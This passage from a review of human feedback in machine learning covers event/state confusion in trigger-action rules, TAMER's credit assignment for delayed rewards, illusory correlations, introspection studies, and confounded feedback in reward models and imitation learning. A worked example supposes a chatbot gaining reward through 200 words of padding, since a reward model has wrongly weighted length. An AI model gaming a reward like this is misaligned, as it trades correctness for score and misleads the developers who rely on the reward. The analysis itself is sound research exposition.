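The difference between marking transitions and marking intervals also causes mistakes in trigger-action rules, such as "if it starts raining, close the windows". Millions of people have written such rules on IFTTT ("if this then that"), an online service that connects devices and apps. The rules involve no machine learning, so mistakes in them show how well people can specify the event they have in mind.

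Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish events, which happen at a single moment, from states, which last for a while. "I arrive at work" is an event and "I am currently at work" is a state. They asked 42 online workers to write rules for a smart home. In one task, work starts at 9:00 and the person wants an email on days they arrive on time. Half the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which sends the email only if the person arrives at exactly 9:00, not if they arrive early. Twelve of the 42 wrote a rule that would work, such as "If it turns 9:00 am and I am currently at work".

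The two location options appeared next to each other on the screen, so most participants had probably seen both. Huang and Cakmak suggest that people may think of "arriving at work" as something that stays true for the rest of the day. If so, the participants knew which fact mattered but chose the wrong description of its timing.

People also forgot to write rules for ending an action. Another task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40 degrees Fahrenheit. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn it on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. A third task asked for an email if anyone moved about the house during working hours. Eight people left out the hours, so their rule would have sent an email whenever anyone moved about the house, including themselves.

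Huang and Cakmak had earlier asked 60 other people to interpret rules that someone else had written. When an event triggered the rule, 76 per cent of answers had the action start at once, compared with 37 per cent when a state triggered it. Many people thought that a rule for "between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" could start at any time within the hour. When an event turned the lights on, 56 per cent of answers had them stay on, compared with 33 per cent when a state did. Many people evidently expected the lights to go off when the state ended, although no rule said so.

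A learner would face the same ambiguity. A trainer who marks rain as relevant may mean the first drops or the whole shower, and a system that assumes one meaning will misread trainers who intended the other.

Better wording can help people predict what a rule will do. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) tested rules for internet-connected household devices on 30 students with no programming experience. Each student read six scenarios and predicted what the rules would do. Half of the rules used "if" for every condition, and the other half used "when" for events and "while" for states. The students got 64 per cent right with "if" and 79 per cent right with "when" and "while".

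Zancanaro and colleagues printed events and states in different colours, and all but two of the students correctly picked out the definition of a state beforehand. The students' errors therefore probably came less from confusing events with states than from misunderstanding how the two combine. One scenario tested a problem called repeated triggering, which Zancanaro and colleagues illustrate with a rule that orders a pizza if its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The system keeps checking the condition, so it keeps ordering pizzas while the owner stays in the area.

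The students' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average, with no significant difference between the two wordings. The study tested only how well people understood finished rules, so it does not show whether "when" and "while" would have helped Huang and Cakmak's participants write a better rule for getting to work on time.

In interviews with 14 other people, Zancanaro and colleagues found that many thought of events as short actions and states as long ones. One person wondered whether stepping into the backyard to fetch a tool counts as being there, since it takes less than a minute. A sensor would register the visit unless somebody had set a minimum stay.

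### How TAMER assigns a delayed reward

A trainer who gives live rewards watches the system act and presses a key for "good" or "bad", without marking where the relevant event starts or ends. The system has to infer which action the key press was about. People need time to react, so the action may be over before they press the key.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a widely used method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent, the program that acts, learns to predict the reward that the trainer would give for each action in each situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The agent does not learn from moments when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

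One of their tests was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, far too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. TAMER therefore divides each reward among the recent actions. It assumes that the trainer had exactly one action in mind and gives each action a credit c, which is the probability that it was the one:

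c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = (time since the action ended) to x = (time since it began)

Here f is the assumed probability density of the trainer's delay. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. An action's credit is then the amount of time it occupied between 0.6 and 0.2 seconds before the feedback, divided by 0.4 seconds.

Suppose the car makes a well-timed push to the left, then four pushes to the right. The trainer likes the push to the left but reacts a little slowly, and presses "good" 0.6 seconds after it ends.

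| Time before the key press | Push | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.60 seconds | Left (the one the trainer liked) | 0 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 seconds | Right | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 seconds | Right | 0.375 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 seconds | Right | 0.25 |
| 0.15 to 0 seconds | Right | 0 |

All the credit goes to pushes to the right. To see what the agent learns, take a simplified version with one weight for "left" and one for "right", both starting at zero. TAMER adds up the weights in proportion to the credits to predict the reward, and then corrects each weight by

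step size × (actual reward − predicted reward) × credit for that kind of push

With a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weight for "right" rises to 0.1 and the weight for "left" stays at zero, so the car pushes right the next time it selects an action.

A faster trainer only partly solves the problem. If the trainer presses the key 0.15 seconds sooner, the push to the left gets a credit of 0.375, but the pushes to the right still share 0.625. Repeating the same sequence with the same reward does not help, because the weights settle at about 0.71 for "left" and 1.18 for "right". The agent needs different evidence, such as a push to the left with something else after it, or a "bad" for pushing right. This is confounded feedback, because the trainer's verdict was correct but fits the later pushes as well.

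The real program also used the car's position and speed, so a misplaced reward would mostly have affected situations like those the car had just been in. Knox and Stone accept that a reward will sometimes concern more than one action, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread out anyway.

Their results suggest that people can train agents despite such errors. Nineteen people trained the car, and on average their agents did better over the first five attempts than two versions of a standard program that learned without a trainer. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the rest. But the agents of the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the better of the two programs. One cannot tell from the scores whether those five people judged the car badly or merely pressed the key at times that did not fit the assumed delay.

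### Other ways of handling delay

The limits of 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are an assumption about the trainer, and other researchers have made very different ones. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to learn the video game Bowling from screen images, and treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. In Mountain Car, a window of that length would cover about 25 pushes. A longer window is more likely to include the action a slow trainer meant, but it also includes many more irrelevant actions.

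Deep TAMER also uses the credit differently. For each action in the window, training reduces

w × (predicted reward − actual reward)²

where w is the credit. Each action therefore has the whole reward as its target, and w only controls how strongly the example counts. If an action's only feedback is a single misplaced "good", the prediction for it still moves towards the full reward, however small w is. Later feedback has to correct the error. This evidently happened often enough in Bowling, since Warnell and colleagues report that agents played better than people after 15 minutes of training.

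*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which takes its feedback from the trainer's voice, multiplies the reward itself by the credit, so an unlikely target gets only a small share. It also uses a curved distribution of delays (a gamma distribution) instead of a flat one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) called the choice of distribution "unclear and largely unexplored" and noted that researchers often fell back on a flat one based on average human reaction time.

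Ignoring the delay in human feedback can cancel the benefit of having a trainer. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) describes an experiment in which agents learned to get through a maze. One agent simply added human feedback to the maze's own reward. It did better than an agent without human feedback when the feedback arrived immediately, but only about as well when the feedback arrived late.

### Reward for the past or the future?

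TAMER relies on an assumption about what the reward means, even if the trainer's reaction time is known perfectly. It chooses only the action expected to earn the most immediate reward from the trainer. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. In Mountain Car, such a trainer would praise the car for backing up the hill opposite the goal to gain momentum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns bad behaviour if the trainer rates only the immediate result. A trainer who pressed "good" whenever the car got closer to the goal would teach it to push against the slope and get stuck.

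COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") interprets feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behavior, so a positive signal means that the action was better than usual. This suits trainers who raise their standards as the agent improves, which Knox and Stone also thought trainers were likely to do. COACH handles delayed feedback with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. But the trace can also credit an irrelevant action that happened shortly before the feedback.

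All these methods assign a reward to past events, but trainers sometimes intend it for future ones. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people who taught a simulated robot a new task with rewards and punishments used the reward signal to guide the robot as well as to judge what it had done. Suppose the robot puts down a spoon and turns to a bowl, and the trainer presses "good" to encourage it to pick up the bowl. TAMER gives no credit to actions that begin after the key press, so the reward goes to putting down the spoon or turning to the bowl instead.

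Early rewards are a different problem from slow reactions. Widening a window of past events can capture the action behind a late reward, but not an action that the trainer rewarded before it happened. From the trainer's point of view, the early reward was correct and well timed.

People's reluctance to punish may make such errors last longer. *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab description of the same line of research, reports that people gave more positive than negative feedback overall. Basic TAMER relies on negative feedback to break bad habits, since the agent keeps choosing an action until that action's predicted reward falls below that of some alternative. If the robot has learned that putting down the spoon earns praise, it may never stop doing so under a trainer who mostly ignores mistakes.

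The MIT researchers also found that people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the agent. They recommend that the agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object before acting on it. The learner would still have to record where the robot was looking when the reward arrived, and allow that the reward might have been about the bowl.

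## Why do people believe an irrelevant feature matters?

Trainers who choose features by their meaning often choose sensibly. The word "hurricane", for example, does indicate an article about hurricanes. But a plausible-sounding link can lead people to see a pattern that isn't in the data or miss one that is. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with clinicians and students rather than people who train AI systems.

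### Links that sound right

*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reviews the classic experiments by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman. In 1967 the Chapmans studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws people and a clinician looks in the drawings for signs of the patient's personality or illness. They asked clinical psychologists which features of the drawings went with which traits. Ninety-one per cent said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82 per cent said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

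The Chapmans then gave drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had paired the statements and drawings at random, yet the students reported the same links as the clinicians. An illusory correlation is a link that people report between two things that are unrelated, much less closely related than people think, or related in the opposite way.

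In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder, and most clinicians believed that certain answers, such as feminine clothing, were signs of it. Students saw the same signs in materials the Chapmans had designed to have no correlation between those answers and homosexuality.

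King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, tested whether the meaning of words produces this effect in graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting. Seventy-eight students spent 15 minutes with a book of 40 handwriting samples, each paired at random with an invented personality profile. The students then answered questions such as whether the people with large handwriting were more egotistical than the rest. King and Koehler also made a second version of the book with every profile reversed, so that someone in the 90th percentile for modesty in one version was in the 10th in the other.

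The students' average judgements from the two versions agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. If the students had followed the data, their judgements should have reversed as well, or stayed near zero. King and Koehler had asked another 80 students how similar pairs of words such as "large" and "egotistical" were in meaning, without mentioning handwriting. Those ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the judgements.

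To test whether the students had seen no links and guessed because the questions seemed to expect an answer, King and Koehler ran a second experiment with 58 students and built four strong links into the book, with correlations of at least 0.95. In each version, two links fitted the meanings of the words and two contradicted them. Where the data contradicted the words, students mostly reported weak links or none. For speed, they reported the opposite of what they had seen. In one version, fast writers were almost always cautious, but students who read it said fast writers were impulsive. Speed and regularity were the hardest features to judge from a finished page, which may have left students more room to see what they expected.

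These results suggest that trainers will name features that resemble the class in meaning, even if the data don't support them, and will overlook useful features that lack this resemblance, such as "writes" in the newsgroup study. Seeing more examples may not help. King and Koehler report that in the Chapmans' experiments, students who went through the drawings once a day for three days saw the illusory links as strongly as before, as did students who could look at each drawing for as long as they liked.

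Trainers will also tend to make the same errors. A majority vote removes mistakes that people make independently but keeps those that most of them share. Nine in ten clinicians, for example, agreed about the eyes. Agreement among trainers is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters, unless someone has checked the feature against outcomes.

Trainers who sort text are at less risk than graphologists of believing an irrelevant feature matters, because a word's meaning is usually related to an article's topic. The risk is greater for features that resemble the class only by metaphor, as large handwriting resembles a large ego, or that are hard to measure, such as the "warmth" of an answer.

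### Remembering the hits

Meaning suggests a link, and selective memory can then appear to confirm it. The nurse who puts "full moon" on a list of features for forecasting admissions has probably seen busy nights at full moon. To find out whether the moon matters, she would need four numbers. Suppose that her ward's records for 360 nights look like this:

| | Busy night | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|
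| Full moon | 4 | 8 |
| No full moon | 116 | 232 |

A third of the nights are busy whether or not the moon is full, so a full moon doesn't predict a busy night. But Watts and colleagues explain that people give too much weight to the top left cell, the busy nights with a full moon, because those cases are memorable and fit what they expect. Few people remember a quiet night without a full moon. In one survey that Watts and colleagues cite, 49.4 per cent of college students believed in a link between the full moon and strange events such as violent crimes and psychiatric admissions. A review of 37 studies found no evidence that people behave more strangely at any phase of the moon.

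Fear can also distort people's estimates of how often two things occur together. In 1989, Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed female students slides of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each slide, and each outcome was equally common after every kind of slide. Women with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often a shock had followed the animal they feared. A trainer who labels threats or medical emergencies might overrate an alarming feature for the same reason, although the experiment did not involve labelling.

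Little research has tried to correct these errors. Watts and colleagues mention a 2011 study in which illusory correlations shrank once people understood when they tend to misjudge links. For other biases, warnings alone have done little, probably because people do not notice their own biases. But a developer can fill in all four cells by checking the ward's records.

### What expertise changes

Training in a subject does not reliably protect people from illusory correlations. In 1976 Dowling and Graham ran an experiment using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians score on ten scales with names such as "Depression". They showed students scale names paired with statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". No statement appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates who knew only the scale names still saw a link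 for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine.

The course had presumably taught the graduate students what each scale meant, which gave them more reasons to expect a link. They were not experienced clinicians, and one comparison of two groups cannot show that expertise generally makes people worse. But the clinicians in the Chapmans' studies did no better than novices either. According to a review that King and Koehler cite, graphologists agree with each other somewhat more than lay people do about what handwriting means (the average correlation between two judges is 0.42 for graphologists and 0.30 for lay people), yet graphologists' predictions of personality have little or no practical value.

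Experts know facts that novices may not. Someone who knows finance recognises "ct" as "cents", which one participant in the word-labelling experiments did not. But experts also learn theories, and a whole profession can share the same wrong ones. So although experts can suggest features that novices would never think of, developers have as much reason to check an expert's list as a novice's.

### Stated and actual reasons

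Trainers may also be wrong about the reasons for their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

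Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by reporting a cause that seems plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone asked why they like a stocking might mention its knit, because that is a more plausible reason than its place on a table. On this account, people give correct reasons when the real cause happens to be plausible, and a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should guess the reasons equally well.

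Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. They gave women a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor and varied five facts about her: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other women, who did not see the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. Nisbett and Bellows calculated each fact's true effect by comparing the ratings of readers whose files included it with the ratings of readers whose files did not.

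| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the readers and the outsiders correctly said that grades affected judgements of intelligence, as everyone knows they are supposed to. For the other qualities, the readers' reports were much closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the actual effects on the readers' judgements. However, the correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five facts, and averages over many readers cannot show whether some individuals knew their own reasons.

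In another of the studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the friendly version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found the same accent irritating. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and said his accent was the reason. This was a naming error, because his coldness had swayed their judgement of the accent. If they had been training a system to rate teachers, they would have named accent as a sign of a bad one.

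People can also believe that something influenced their judgment when it had no effect. When a power saw ran outside a film screening, 55 per cent of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched in quiet.

### Objections to the stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some of the studies, the factor the researchers varied may have been a minor cause, so participants who named something else may have been right. This last point casts doubt on an inference that Nihm describes in *Self-reports on mental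 processes*, in which psychologists conclude that people do not understand the causes of their own behaviour because they fail to identify the variable the experimenter manipulated. The objection is weaker for the stockings, since the pairs were identical and shoppers could not have been right to name a difference in quality.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested for the wrong kind of knowledge. In its view, introspection concerns the process of deciding, but the study asked about the causes of that process. Shoppers might know that they compared the stockings and chose one without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This may defend introspection, but it does not help a developer who asks people which features influenced their choices, because that is a question about causes.

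### Estimating a judge's real weights

Researchers can check what a trainer says about their choices by estimating, from many of those choices, how much each feature mattered. Psychologists often do this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, a judge sees only cues to the truth, as a clinician sees a patient's drawing but not the illness. Researchers estimate how strongly each cue is related to the truth and, separately, to the judge's verdicts. A cue misleads the judge if it affects the verdicts but is unrelated to the truth.

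For a choice between options A and B, a simple version of the judge's side is

P(judge chooses A) = σ( Σ w_k (a_k − b_k) )

where a_k and b_k are the values of cue k in the two options, and w_k is the weight that the judge gives to it. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that adds up weighted features. Suppose a rater compares two equally correct answers, one of which is 100 words longer, and picks the longer one 73 per cent of the time. The weight of length is then about 1 per 100 words. If the rater prefers a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length 95 per cent of the time, the weight of correctness is about 3. A wrong answer with 300 extra words would then win half the time against a correct one. If the rater also says that length does not matter, the developer has found a gap between the stated and the actual weight.

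As with a reward model, the estimate depends on choices in which the cues vary separately.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test how well people know their own weights. In each of three studies, about 300 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted. On average, a person's stated weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

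Only 40 per cent of the participants combined graded weights as the formula above assumes. The others took shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices. They think earlier studies probably misjudged how well people know their own reasons, because those studies assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes.

Outsiders estimated a participant's weights less accurately than the participant did, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them a bonus for accurate estimates. The outsiders' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films. The result also surprised decision scientists. The 147 who read a description of the study of homes predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

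This is good evidence that people can know how much they care about things like size and traffic. It is weaker evidence that they can recognize influences nobody thinks to list, such as an option's position on the screen. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they were choosing for themselves. Data annotators judge items for somebody else, often by the hundred, so their reports may be less accurate. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves did not predict it. A developer therefore cannot identify reliable annotators by asking them how introspective they are.

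When the weights a rater claims to give each feature differ from the weights fitted to their choices, the fitted weights better predict the rater's next choice, but the stated weights may be closer to what the rater intends. For example, a rater who says that only correctness matters is right about the task even if length has swayed half of their choices. Their answer is useful for labeling which features are relevant, but misleading as an explanation of their preference labels.

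### Using the same data twice

Even a trainer with good judgement can endorse a chance pattern in the training data after being shown it. Suppose a program finds that reviews containing "steel" happen to have low ratings. It shows this to the trainer, who thinks of a reason why steel pans might disappoint and confirms that the word matters. If the program treats the answer as independent knowledge, it counts the same few reviews twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this "double use of data". It leads to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

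Their correction tries to work out what the trainer knew before seeing the screen. The program shows the probability p that a word is relevant, and the trainer answers with a probability q. Daee and colleagues assume that the trainer combined the program's estimate with his or her own knowledge by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds,

q / (1 − q) = K × p / (1 − p)

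where K measures how strongly the trainer's own knowledge speaks for the word. Dividing the trainer's odds by the program's odds gives K, and the program updates its model with K alone.

If the program shows 0.70 and the trainer answers 0.70, K is 1 and the answer adds nothing. A program that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply the two sets of odds and raise its estimate to about 0.84. The correction gives disagreement more weight. In the study, the program gave "recommend" a probability of only 0.16, while people who saw this estimate answered 0.74 on average. Considering that word alone, an uncorrected program would arrive at about 0.35, because it would count its low estimate again after people had already taken it into account. The corrected program would use 0.74.

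Daee and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. The program had to learn to predict star ratings from 824 words and phrases, using only 500 reviews. Forty-eight students and researchers used sliders to say how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be relevant. Every slider started at zero for some participants and at the program's estimate for the others, who were told this. Daee and colleagues excluded three people, which left groups of 23 and 22.

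| Condition | Average squared error on 4,649 new reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the program's estimate | 1.744 |
| The same answers after the correction | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people, and on average it helped most for those who said they had considered the program's estimates. It increased the benefit of their feedback by about 40 per cent. However, showing people the estimates did not make the results worse than starting at zero. The experiment therefore shows that double counting wasted some of what people knew, but not that it did more harm than good.

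People who saw the program's estimates gave answers that had an average correlation of 0.46 with those estimates, compared with 0.33 for people who did not see them. The second group must have agreed with the program for other reasons, most likely because "great" and "disappointed" do indicate ratings. After the correction, the first group's correlation fell to −0.017, well below 0.33, so the method may have removed some genuine knowledge along with the repetition of the estimates. For example, a trainer who was already sure about "great" cannot show it by moving a slider that starts at 1.00.

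Daee and colleagues accept that people do not generally reason by Bayes' theorem. A slider's starting position can also act as an anchor, pulling a person's answer towards it whether or not they consider it informative. The correction also requires a record of what the trainer saw. It could not have helped with "bell", the mistranslation of "Nobel" that Raghavan marked as relevant, because she knew the news collection from earlier work and no program had recorded what she learned from it.

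## How can correct feedback still teach the wrong feature?

In confounded feedback, the trainers' judgements are sound, but an irrelevant feature fits them nearly as well as the relevant one, so the learner has very little evidence for choosing between the two. By contrast, a clinician who takes unusual eyes in a drawing as a sign of suspiciousness has made a mistake that records of real patients could correct.

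### A hundred pairs of answers

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The correct answer is longer in 90 pairs and shorter in 10. The raters ignore length and pick the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, however long it is.

| | Pairs | Raters choose the correct answer | Raters choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 90 | 72 | 72 |
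| Correct answer is shorter | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 74 |

A reward model that uses only length matches 74 of the 100 labels, and one that uses only correctness matches 80. A developer who checked only agreement with the labels might therefore be satisfied with either.

A model with both features can separate them. Score correctness as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and length as 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the correct answer is then the sum of the two weights if that answer is longer, and their difference if it is shorter. The odds are 4 to 1 in both groups, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39:

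w_correct + w_length = 1.39

w_correct − w_length = 1.39

Correctness therefore gets a weight of 1.39 and length gets 0. The model has learned the right feature, even though the correct answer was also the longer one in nine out of ten pairs.

However, the second equation comes entirely from the ten pairs in which length and correctness conflict. Suppose the raters happen to pick the correct answer in six of those pairs instead of eight. The odds fall to 6 to 4, whose logarithm is 0.41, and the weights become 0.90 for correctness and 0.49 for length. Length now counts more than half as much as correctness, although no rater cared about it. Raters who are right 80 per cent of the time have about a 12 per cent chance of getting six or fewer of the ten pairs right.

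A correct answer still scores higher than a longer wrong one under these weights. But a chatbot trained on this reward can choose how long its answers are. If the reward model added 0.49 for every extra 100 words, 200 words of padding would add 0.98 to the score, more than being correct would.

Raters who are swayed by length could produce the same labels. If they gave correctness a weight of 0.90 and length a weight of 0.49, they would pick the correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was longer and 60 per cent when it was shorter. Their most likely results would be 72 correct picks in the 90 pairs where the correct answer is longer and 6 in the 10 where it is shorter. These raters are less than three times as likely to get 6 out of 10 as raters who ignore length, so a developer can tell little from the labels about whether to change the raters' instructions or the pairs.

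More pairs of the same kind would help, because 1,000 pairs would include 100 conflicts, and raters who ignore length would almost never drop to 60 per cent on that many. Without conflicting pairs, only the first equation remains, so any two weights that add to 1.39 fit equally well, including 0 for correctness and 1.39 for length. A million more pairs without conflicts would not narrow the choice. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights, which here would give each feature a weight of about 0.69.

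Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how a language reward model changes as conflicting examples become rarer. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preference labels with a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. The reward models received only the text. The researchers tested them on new pairs with the same correlation between the two features as in training, and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

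| Correlation between the features in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Both features were relevant here, so the models misjudged how much each one counted rather than adopting a spurious one. The difficulty is the same, though, and an ordinary test would hardly reveal it, because accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar pairs, compared with 6.7 on the others. The two scores correlate at 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so the problem does not require unusual data.

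The purpose of the rating can also correlate with the type of prompt. In another dataset, raters who judged helpfulness saw mostly ordinary requests, while raters who judged harmlessness saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on such data and told each model which purpose applied. They then tested the models with the purposes swapped, using artificial labels for the missing combinations. All three models scored just under 55 per cent, little better than guessing.

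### Demonstrations and the brake light

Demonstrations add another difficulty, because the demonstrator's actions leave traces in the recording. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The program could learn to brake for pedestrians or to brake when the light is on.

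Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. In each image, the light reflects the driver's previous action. The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore wrong for only two of the 600 images, the one where the driver starts braking and the one where the driver stops braking. It would do just as well on recordings the program had never seen. But when the program drives, the light comes on only if the program brakes, and the program brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

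If the developers cover the dashboard, an otherwise identical program has to respond to the pedestrian and drives well, so the extra information made the imitator worse. In ordinary prediction, an extra feature that correlates with the answer does little harm as long as new data resemble the old. But an imitator produces its own new data, because each of its actions affects what the camera records next. The dashboard light correlated with the right action only while a competent driver controlled the car.

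To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on five simulated tasks: Mountain Car, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari video games. Some imitators were given a record of the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Others learned from the same demonstrations without the record. As the number of demonstrations grew, the imitators without the record came close to the demonstrator's score. Those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the record predicted the demonstrator's moves better on unseen recordings but played worse.

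The researchers had planted the misleading feature in these tasks, and a program had supplied the demonstrations. For more realistic evidence, they point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One imitator received an overhead view of the road and the car's recent path, and the other received only the view. The imitator with the path predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but the one without it drove nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely between runs. This fits the brake-light explanation, because a car's recent path largely reveals what the driver has just been doing, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

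### Asking the expert or trying it out

Recordings alone often cannot show which features caused the demonstrator's actions, but changing a feature can. For example, one could show the driver the same road with the brake light on and off, and ask each time whether to brake. The driver would give the same answer both times.

Checking every possible set of causes in this way would take too long, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to imitate the demonstrator using any set of features. During training, a random mask hides some features, and the network also receives the mask, so it learns how to act from the remaining features. Each mask represents a different hypothesis about which features the demonstrator was responding to.

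They tried two ways of choosing among the masks. With expert queries, the program collects situations where the masked versions' actions differ most and asks the expert what to do. A version that brakes for the light will soon choose a different action from the expert. With trial runs, the program performs the task under different masks and records each total score. A linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score, and the program tries promising masks more often.

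Both methods found the true causes in Mountain Car and the hopping robot. Finding them through trial runs took only tens of attempts. Expert queries brought a smaller improvement, but required far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly collects the expert's answers about situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach similar scores in Mountain Car and tens of thousands for the robot.

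In the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. But trial runs can be dangerous, since a learner cannot safely test in traffic whether it should brake for pedestrians. They also require a score for each attempt, and people often give demonstrations because nobody has managed to write down how to score the task.

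Both methods also need features that the program can hide separately. Mixing the three inputs to Mountain Car, so that each number combined all three, made the results worse. Camera images also mix features, so for the games a separate network first had to turn each image into a few dozen roughly independent numbers.

Later researchers tried to avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action, a common case in which developers already know which feature to distrust. Its method needs no interaction with the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting position to work out which features to hide, without questioning the expert or using a score. They prove that,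 under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influenced the expert, though it may leave irrelevant ones in place.

### Which features do players use?

People can also demonstrate a task instead of ticking the features they consider relevant from a list. Cobo, Zang and colleagues argue in *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration* that asking people directly requires them to understand the features and the consequences of choosing them. A person who plays a game reveals something about the relevant features without having to name any.

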